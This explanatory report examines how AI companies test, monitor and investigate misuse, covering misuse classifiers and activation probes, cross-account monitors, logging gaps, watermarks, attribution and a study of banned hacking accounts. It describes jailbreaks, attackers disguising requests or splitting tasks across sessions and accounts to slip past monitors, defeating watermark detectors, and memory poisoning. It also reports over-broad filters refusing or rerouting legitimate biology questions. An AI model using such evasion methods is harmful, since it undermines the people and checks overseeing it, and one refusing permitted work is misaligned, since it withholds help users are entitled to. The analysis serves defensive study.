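| 2,000 | 0.15% | up to 15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But Microsoft's reviewers found some potentially harmful images, which raises the limit. If they found five in 2,000 images, for instance, the limit would be about 0.5%, or more than 50,000 images in ten million.

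The calculation also assumes that the reviewed images resemble the ones people will ask for. Most users want something harmless, so the model may fail far less often for them than in a safety test, but a person who wants abusive images will look for the prompts that work.

Microsoft found that the doubtful images appeared sporadically, which it took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable weakness. Ordinary users will seldom see one, but a persistent abuser can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.15% per attempt, 500 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one harmful image. Test reports should therefore include how often a harmful request succeeds after many attempts as well as after one.

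### What the review counts measure

Companies publish figures for how much reviewing and testing they do. The table shows what the main ones count.

| Company and figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, nearly 2,500 | July 2025 to June 2026 | Generative AI products and features submitted for review before release |
| Microsoft, over 450 | July 2025 to June 2026 | "Sensitive Use" cases, which could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights |
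| Microsoft, over 100 | 2025 | Operations by its AI Red Team |
| Google, over 350 | 2025 | Exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team |

Microsoft calls the 2,500 "reviews" in one place, cases that employees submitted "to receive guidance" in another, and "releases" in a third. These may not be the same, since a team can ask for guidance and then drop the product. Some Sensitive Use cases may also be among the 2,500, so adding the two figures could count some products twice.

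To keep up with 2,500 a year, or about ten every working day, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. This leaves the experts more time for difficult cases. A wrong answer could result in requirements that are too light for a dangerous product, so the company has added quality checks to prevent that.

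Google's 350 exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents. Its red team works without a fixed script to find problems that standard tests miss. Automated attacks supplement the human ones. For the agent in Google's Chrome browser, security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models produce further versions. Testing an agent on the live internet could harm other people, so Google has built a closed copy of typical online services.

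None of these figures shows how many weaknesses were found, what share of them the company fixed before launch, or how many products it delayed or abandoned. Microsoft says its red-team testing grew 1.5-fold in a year. That could mean more thorough testing of each product, or just more products.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from problems that testing missed. Microsoft first gave MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers, then opened a public preview in August 2026. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went to members of an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Google expands its products gradually across languages and regions to leave time for safety work on each.

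The company has to decide who gets access first and how long to wait before a wider release. Waiting costs revenue and keeps a useful product from people who would use it well. If the first users are selected business customers, they will report bugs and confusing answers, but few of them are likely to be scammers, so seeing little misuse during a preview is weak evidence that there will be little after wider release.

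Releasing a model in stages works best when the company can still reverse its decision. It can quickly withdraw a hosted product or add a filter, but it can't recall published weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave outsiders less than two weeks to test the hosted version before the weights were due. AISI published its comparison in December, after the weights were public.

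Testing a model earlier does not guarantee a different decision about its release. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of the previous model, K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the model's weights. AISI has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

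### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Companies can also mark a model's output so that others can recognize it later. This may help a social network or a journalist identify a deceptive picture, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that says where the content came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under this standard, the software that makes a picture records the picture's origin, adds a hash of the content and signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. The record can be lost because it is separate from the visible picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website that converts uploaded files may delete it.

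A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes small changes to images, audio and video that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, it slightly shifts the model's choice of words. A watermark holds less information than a C2PA record, and the detector gives a probability rather than a signed statement. The company must also decide who may use the detector, because a forger with access can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark, but if only the company has access, nobody else can check a suspicious file.

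Microsoft combines the two methods because they fail in different circumstances. The table lists expectations based on how each method works, not measured survival rates.

| What happens to the picture | C2PA record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| A website deletes the metadata | Lost | Survives |
| Someone crops or compresses it heavily | Lost, or no longer matches the picture | May become too weak to detect |
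| Another AI model redraws it | Lost, unless that tool preserves it | May disappear |

Google describes embedding provenance signals in "every synthetic output", and Microsoft describes attaching them "across relevant product surfaces". These statements are about how many outputs carry a signal when they leave the company. They don't give the share that still carry one after someone has edited the file or posted it elsewhere, which is the figure that matters to someone who finds the picture online.

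A company could test fairly cheaply whether its detector still recognizes marked pictures after people share and edit them. It could post 1,000 marked pictures on each large social network, download them again and count how many the detector recognizes, then repeat the test after common edits. It should also run the detector on genuine photographs, because a false alarm could discredit real evidence.

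Even a very durable mark identifies only pictures from tools that add one. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often turn off the marking. A platform therefore can't assume that an unmarked picture is genuine.

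## Detecting misuse once a model is in use

Suppose a romance scammer asks a hosted chatbot to translate a message begging for money. Several automated checks can run on the request before any employee knows about it. The provider may refuse that request within seconds. It may also flag the account, which can lead someone to examine what else the account has done.

### From the first signal to a human reviewer

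Detection usually starts with classifiers. If one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer, each may miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Anthropic's early classifiers had this weakness, and attackers exploited it by disguising their requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that reads the request and answer together. The replacement cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by human red teamers, but used 50% more computing power.

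Probes are a check that takes less computing. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment it processes. A probe is a small classifier that checks these numbers for patterns that tend to accompany harmful requests or answers. Running it takes little extra computing because the model has already produced the activations. Anthropic now runs a probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes this system, found that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Google has also added probes to its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

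Hash matching can find known illegal files among uploaded images. OpenAI (2025) combines blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation with a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn.

Users also report problems, but many of their reports are not confirmed. Of the AI cases that Microsoft sorted by outcome in 2025, about 40% were not a vulnerability, were not a safety harm, or could not be reproduced. Another 13% involved harm caused by AI output.

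Tips from other companies are valuable because they can draw on what happens to victims. A request to translate a love letter looks harmless to a classifier, but WhatsApp could give OpenAI a lead on the Cambodian scam network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. Once investigators have found one bad account, they can look for others linked to it, such as by a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts. These links justify further investigation but don't prove misuse, since a family or an office may share a card.

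Finally, a person reads the flagged material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that staff "may review" it, which leaves open how much they read. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* also describes human reviewers but doesn't give the number of flags or reviewers.

A Florida arrest in autumn 2026 followed this route. According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged a woman's messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, an employee read them and judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. This account is based on an arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

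### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A second, slower filter rechecks every flag, keeping 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Abusive conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are right |
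|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second filter | 8,550 | 9,999 | 46% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless conversations, but with about 100 million harmless conversations, that comes to about a million false flags.

Suppose the 100 million conversations took place in one week, a review takes five minutes, and each reviewer spends 30 hours a week reading. The provider would need about 2,800 reviewers without the second filter and about 52 with it. But the second filter also discards 950 correct flags, which brings the total missed by the two stages to 1,450 of the 10,000 abusive conversations.

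A flag that remains at the end justifies a closer look but not a ban. If the provider automatically banned everyone still flagged, it would ban nearly 10,000 innocent people (assuming one conversation each), more than the number of abusers it caught. If reviewers read every remaining flag and cleared 98% of the innocent people, about 200 would still be wrongly banned.

The result also depends on how rare the abuse is. If only one conversation in a million were abusive, as might be the case for attempts to make a biological weapon, the same two filters would leave about 86 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Readers can't judge how reliable a company's flags are from its catch rate alone; they also need the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common the abuse is.

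### What published tests show

Companies have published some real error rates, mostly for systems that block an answer on the spot.

| System | Result against harmful use | Effect on harmless use | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% more refusals | 23.7% more computing |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | One high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% refused | About 1% more computing |
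| Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, 2026 | 93.1% of harmful passages caught | At most 5% of difficult harmless sessions flagged | 0.6% less output, plus one graphics processor |

Each test counted something different, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the line between allowed and forbidden is often clearer than in hacking. The 0.38% figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 real conversations, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 0.05% figure is more reliable because it is based on a month of real traffic.

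The two-stage design accounts for much of the improvement. According to a United Nations University summary, the first probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. If the final rate is 0.05%, the second stage must dismiss roughly 99% of those flags, about as many as in the invented example. At that rate, 100 million conversations would still include about 50,000 wrongful refusals.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the hacking probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. Labelling passages rather than whole sessions teaches the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. With false alarms limited to 5%, as for the probe, a separate language model reading the text caught only 72.7% of the harmful passages. That false-alarm rate is far too high for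 routine human review. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer alarms than the difficult sessions in the test, though the result doesn't show how many fewer. Another language model supplied the training labels, so the probe may have inherited its mistakes.

Repeated attempts at misuse matter when monitoring a model in use, as they do in testing before release. OpenAI's 2025 monitor for its models o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky prompts about biological and chemical threats in simulated tests, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The tests did not account for people who reword a blocked request and try again.

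An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. A biologist may ask about pathogens all day, though most people never do. When Anthropic's filters flag a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. When the filters flag a question by mistake, switching to a weaker model is at least a milder penalty than a refusal or a ban.

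### Work spread over sessions and accounts

All these systems judge a single exchange or session, but misuse can be spread over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters, in which somebody planning a break-in asks about a weakness in a company's software one day and about remote access the next. Each question on its own could come from an administrator protecting the same software.

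Monitors have trouble with divided tasks even within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. The best approach separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, but every monitor was poor at finding where the harm began when a user had split the task into innocent-looking parts. If a monitor recognizes the harm only after the last part, investigators can still use the result, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

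Account-level analysis adds the user's history, so an investigator can see whether the person who asked about the software flaw later asked how to copy the company's data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of techniques an account used, an obvious warning sign, correlated only slightly with the risk it posed. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many techniques as the highest-risk one, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. That group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack without human direction.

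Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour that marked the riskiest accounts. The study can't show how well this works, because it included only accounts that the company had already caught and understood in detail. It also had no comparison group of professional security testers, whose work may look much like that of the riskiest accounts.

Looking across accounts can reveal a pattern that no single history contains. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works in three steps:

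1. An ordinary monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score.
2. Software groups the conversation with similar ones from other users.
3. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

In simulated traffic, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack split up within one session but only about a fifth of those split across accounts. A group-level monitor detected the cross-account attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused the same ones on several accounts.

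Those simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the advantage shrank as the proportion of harmless conversations grew. The hypothetical provider above has about 10,000 harmless conversations for each abusive one, so a real service could benefit much less. Grouping also creates a new kind of false alarm. Thirty students doing the same security exercise might look like a coordinated attack, and a reviewer who trusted the grouping could ban the whole class.

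### Detection depends on logs

A company can compare conversations only if it has recorded them. Microsoft searches M365 Copilot logs both as events happen and afterward. Its system looks for jailbreaks spread over several messages, prompt injection, and "memory poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in what the assistant retains between conversations. Searching old logs lets investigators apply what they learn from a new attack to earlier activity.

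Customers use Microsoft's Unified Audit Log to check who opened which file, but under certain conditions Copilot could read a file without leaving the usual record. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to collect confidential documents without the employer's log showing it.

Microsoft could still investigate because a separate logging system had captured the activity. The company analysed over 90 million log entries to see which customers the fault might have affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed exploitation, and it repaired the log. If the faulty log had been the only one, a lack of suspicious entries would not have shown whether anyone had exploited the fault.

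The fault appears to be the one that Zack Korman, a technology executive, noticed in July 2025, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives Korman's own account. The fault could occur by accident, so many customers probably had incomplete logs. Another researcher had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" but said in August 2025 that it had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft's 2026 report presents the episode as a test that its investigators passed, and leaves out the dispute over notification. Customers had only the faulty log, so they had to rely on Microsoft's conclusion.

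Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents did not log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. A company should therefore regularly perform known actions and check that each one appears in its logs.

### What providers cannot see

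Developers have no logs of how people use a downloaded model, so abuse is discovered only through victims, the police or the platforms where the output appears. If abusers switched from a hosted model to a downloadable one, the host's detection figures would fall even though the harm continued.

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers sent through its API, the interface for other companies' software, for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. Approved customers can exclude their content from these logs. Automated checks still examine each request as it arrives, but OpenAI can't go back to the text if a pattern emerges a week later. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

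Stolen or resold access hides who is using an account. If a criminal uses a bank's stolen access key, the records point to the bank, and a ban would cut off the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. A reseller can mix many people's requests in one account or spread one person's requests over many accounts, as the resellers in Anthropic's distillation cases did. Analysing an account then shows the reseller's business rather than any one user's behaviour.

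### The privacy dispute

Keeping more conversations for longer and letting staff read them could close some of these gaps, but privacy advocates have good reason to object. People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. According to the sheriff, the woman in the Florida case said she had used Claude like a "diary". Stored conversations can also reach people outside the company. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes The Washington Post's description of chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police and opponents in lawsuits can seek.

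False alarms strengthen the objection. In the invented example, reviewers would read nearly 10,000 innocent conversations in a week, even after a second filter had removed 99% of the false flags. Some innocent users are also more likely than average to trigger a filter, such as a novelist writing about a murder, a nurse asking about overdoses or a frightened person describing violent thoughts.

Companies say that some attacks become visible only over time. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their conversations for at least 30 days. According to Axios, Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also says that it doesn't train models on business customers' data without permission. But banks, law firms and others often have confidentiality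 duties that make any such storage difficult, even if the provider promises not to train on the data without permission.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed ways to compare conversations without letting their staff read them. OpenAI announced its Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer receives the full alert. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible CSAM for staff to review, because US law requires it to report apparent CSAM.

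In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and their own staff receive the flags, so Anthropic employees don't need to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal after less than three months. Anthropic has temporarily accepted a monitoring gap that it had called essential to close.

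These designs suit a customer who wants to catch a thief or a rogue employee. They work less well if the customer is the abuser, because the abuser then holds the best evidence. OpenAI can still act on its limited signal, but its staff would have to decide whether to restrict a business without seeing what it had done. A customer who objects can choose to share the conversations. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such systems. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content.

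Companies can also study conversations in bulk after removing information that identifies people. Microsoft analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations this way to learn how people use the assistant on different devices and at different times of day. A similar analysis could reveal a sudden rise in requests for fake invoices, which would help a company decide what its classifiers should look for. But the company couldn't work out whom to ban without tracing the requests back to particular accounts, which would undo some of the privacy protection. Even with names removed, a conversation that describes a person's job, illness and home town may still identify them.

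Most individual users get none of the new protections. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for businesses and developers, and its zero-retention option doesn't cover people with free or personal paid ChatGPT accounts.

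## Investigating a case and grading its effect

Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the company knows that one conversation looks like misuse. Investigators then have to work out what the person was trying to do, which other accounts belong to the same operation, who runs it, and whether it had any effect outside the chatbot.

### Reconstructing an operation

Anthropic's investigators begin with the account's history, which may show someone choosing targets and drafting posts before anything is public. To follow the text after it leaves the chatbot, they depend on public material, data from other companies and press reports.

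A link between accounts is more convincing when several pieces of evidence support it. In one case, about 70 news websites looked independent but shared a single hosting setup. Someone in France had registered their domains within a ten-week period. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Unrelated sites often share a host, but the combination of these facts is hard to explain as coincidence. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency but couldn't identify the agency's customers.

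Investigators compare a user's conversations with public evidence to see whether the generated text was used. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user who got seven posts from one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, but could not confirm how the text reached those accounts. In another case, they checked the supposed author of dozens of articles, a "Dr Manuel Godsin" who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. The university's library had no record of him, and his photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

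A failed search is weaker evidence, because people edit what a chatbot gives them. OpenAI found that someone had removed the dashes from published articles, apparently to hide that AI had written them.

Harm to victims is often the hardest thing to establish. When OpenAI banned a network that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men, it again had little evidence beyond the scammers' own messages. The messages suggested the network was taking in thousands of dollars a day, but scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI had better evidence about a group posing as lawyers who recover lost money, because the FBI had issued a public warning about that scam.

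### Attribution and confidence

Anthropic says who is behind an operation only "where the evidence allows". The owners of three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their identities with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, but they repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Because users can lie about where they work, Anthropic checked the claims against public information. Language and working hours are weaker clues because millions of innocent people share them.

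A confidence level describes how well the evidence supports one claim, and a case can contain several. Anthropic describes an operation that tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government. It has only low confidence in a narrower claim, that the operation was run by a contractor for Chinese state security rather than directly by an agency. A reader who remembers only "low confidence" might wrongly conclude that the link to China was a guess.

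Press coverage can make an attribution look better supported than it is. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) repeats Anthropic's "high confidence" that officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were behind a campaign. *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) covers the same findings. Because both articles rely on Anthropic's investigation, they count as one source for the attribution.

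### Uplift

Uplift is how much more harm someone causes with AI than they would without it. Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast the person works, and scale is roughly how many targets or posts they can handle. Depth is vaguer, but in a break-in it would include how far the attacker gets into the victim's systems.

The definition is about harm, but investigators mostly see output. Suppose a propagandist needs four hours to write 50 posts by hand and ten minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot makes the writing 24 times as fast, but it adds almost no harm if only the propagandist's own fake accounts ever see the posts.

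Investigators rarely see the same person do the same job without AI, so they usually have to estimate what would have happened without it. One of OpenAI's cases, a batch of AI-written posts on X, comes closer to a comparison. One post got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. That seems right, but since AI wrote all of the posts, the comparison can't show how human-written ones would have done.

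In the other case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The campaign therefore did not need ChatGPT's help with planning. The case doesn't show whether it could have gone ahead without any AI, because the user's reports mentioned Chinese models that the wider programme was using.

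### The Breakout Scale

For influence operations, Anthropic and OpenAI also grade how far the content spread. They use a scale that Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Nimmo was then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*.

Measuring influence directly would take opinion polls before, during and after a campaign, and some way to separate the campaign's effect from everything else that changes people's minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous method is to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Nimmo considered direct measurement impractical while an operation is still running. The scale instead tracks whether content moves from one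 community to another, which investigators can observe.

An operation plants its content at an "insertion point", such as a group of users on one platform. A "breakout" occurs when the content spreads from there to a new audience without the operation pushing it. The examples in the table are Nimmo's.

| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
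| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | A pro-Chinese network ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and only its own members reacted |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on several | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar from an Iranian operation |
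| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russian hackers leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the party's chairwoman resigned |

A grade describes potential impact at one moment and can fall later. In 2016 a Russian group organized two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

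An operation with a small audience can receive a higher grade than one with a large audience. OpenAI put a campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader at the low end of Category Four because some Argentine news sites had published its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The Russian network Rybar has 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, but OpenAI rated its operation lower, at the top of Category Three, because OpenAI found no mainstream outlet amplifying the content.

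### The Kenyan operation: Category One

Anthropic found an influence operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. One person had used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50, instructing it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the posts praised Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

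The person supplied the topics, arguments and hashtags, so Claude mainly added volume and a natural tone. In Anthropic's terms, this is uplift in scale. The person also used the same method to advertise shops, which suggests the work of a marketing business.

Anthropic calls the campaign domestic and "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition, but found no evidence of government involvement and doesn't know who ran it. It also says it removed "the organization behind" the activity. "Organization" probably means a customer account, since Anthropic hadn't identified the group responsible.

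The operation got the lowest grade because the posts stayed within one network on one platform. It would have been Category Two if Kenyans outside the network had spread the posts on X, or if investigators had also found them on Facebook, even with no genuine readers there. The actor had formatted the posts for several platforms, so a search limited to X could have missed copies elsewhere. Category Three would have required people outside the network to spread the posts on several platforms. The operation would have reached Category Four if, for example, a Kenyan newspaper had quoted the posts as proof of public gratitude.

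Anthropic says the campaign failed "to reach or influence any real people", which is a stronger claim than the scale can support. The network apparently included local influencers, who may have real followers, and people who read a post without reacting leave no visible trace.

Exposing an operation can also spread it. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), an article from a Nairobi news outlet, described the campaign's targets and storylines the day after Anthropic's disclosure. Nimmo notes that even hostile coverage can help an operation by introducing it to a new audience. A grade should therefore carry a date, preferably one before the company's announcement.

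### The UAE operation: Category Three

The campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, was more ambitious. A single actor gave Claude a standing set of instructions that carried the same mission through hundreds of sessions. The work had five strands:

- a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts
- a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports
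- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither speech mentioned the UAE
- files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan

Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials. It says the instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and that the actor also paid for the network of fake accounts. Its full evidence isn't public, so outsiders can see what kind of evidence it had but can't check it.

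The grade is harder to defend than the attribution. Anthropic says it assigned Category Three because the activity ran "across several social media platforms". Under Nimmo's definition, that alone qualifies only for Category Two. Category Three requires breakouts on several platforms, and the one example Anthropic shows is a burst of near-identical graphics from coordinated accounts on X. Anthropic may have seen genuine users spreading the content elsewhere, but it doesn't describe any in the case study.

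Other grades in the report are similarly inconsistent. Anthropic gave a Two to a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts, because it was on several platforms but had not reached authentic communities. It gave a Three to a Bangladeshi operation, although it found no evidence that the operation's videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. Comparing two operations by grade can therefore mislead unless the reader also checks the evidence given for each grade.

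Anthropic says it would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy to give the UAE operation a higher grade. The report is unclear about what happened to the UN testimony, which might seem to provide that evidence. Its overview of trends mentions "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study says Anthropic cannot confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience.

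Even if the speeches were delivered, that alone wouldn't determine the grade. The operation had chosen the two speakers, so their speeches would be another insertion point. The case could have merited a Five if an unconnected politician had repeated the claims, or a Six if the Council had changed a decision because of them.

The testimony also shows a weakness in the scale, because a speech meant to persuade a few dozen diplomats can succeed without spreading widely, as can a file on one journalist. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations that seek wide exposure but not for those that build relationships or join communities. It proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI. Until companies adopt a framework like this, a low grade is poor evidence that a targeted operation failed.

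### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in the year to March 2026, which gives a broader picture of how attackers use AI than single cases do. The sample doesn't include every account banned for hacking in that period, because the researchers picked accounts they knew enough about to classify the methods used.

The researchers based the classification on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). Each technique has an identifier, such as T1087 for finding out which user accounts exist on a victim's system. The researchers summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations covering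 482 techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities of any kind | 69% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) lists 560 accounts, or 67.3%, under "writing malware". The wider category of developing capabilities adds only 14 accounts. One account can appear in several rows.

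Percentages of accounts can also differ widely from percentages of observations. Lateral movement, which means moving through a network, appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations. The telecoms company Verizon used 11 months of the data in its annual report on data breaches, and press reports of that earlier version show a similar problem. TechTarget wrote that attackers used AI across 15 techniques, which sounds like a total. CGTN (2026) reported 15 as the typical number for one actor, which fits the full study's median of 16.

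According to CGTN, Verizon concluded that AI mainly helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. This suggests that the uplift was in speed and scale rather than in new kinds of attack. Verizon warned that its assessment might soon be out of date.

### What separated high-risk from low-risk actors

Guru and colleagues gave each actor a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person poses, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. They add these numbers rather than multiplying them. Someone with clear intent and working malware but no known victim might get 30, 25 and 0. Multiplying would give zero and hide the case, while adding gives 55. The score therefore ranks cases by how worrying they are and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

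The highest-risk actors were the most likely to use AI inside a network they had already broken into. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Stealing stored passwords was also much more common among the highest-scoring accounts.

Actors' technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of their score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic expects work inside networks to become a less useful warning sign as more attackers do it. It expects the software that attackers build around a model, which set the 2025 espionage group apart, to remain a useful sign for longer.

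This finding results partly from the scoring method. The researchers say that lateral movement and similar activities carry the highest risk weight, so people who did these things would tend to score highly. They also tested whether skill distorted the ranking, and removing it changed the order very little, but that test doesn't remove the circularity for lateral movement.

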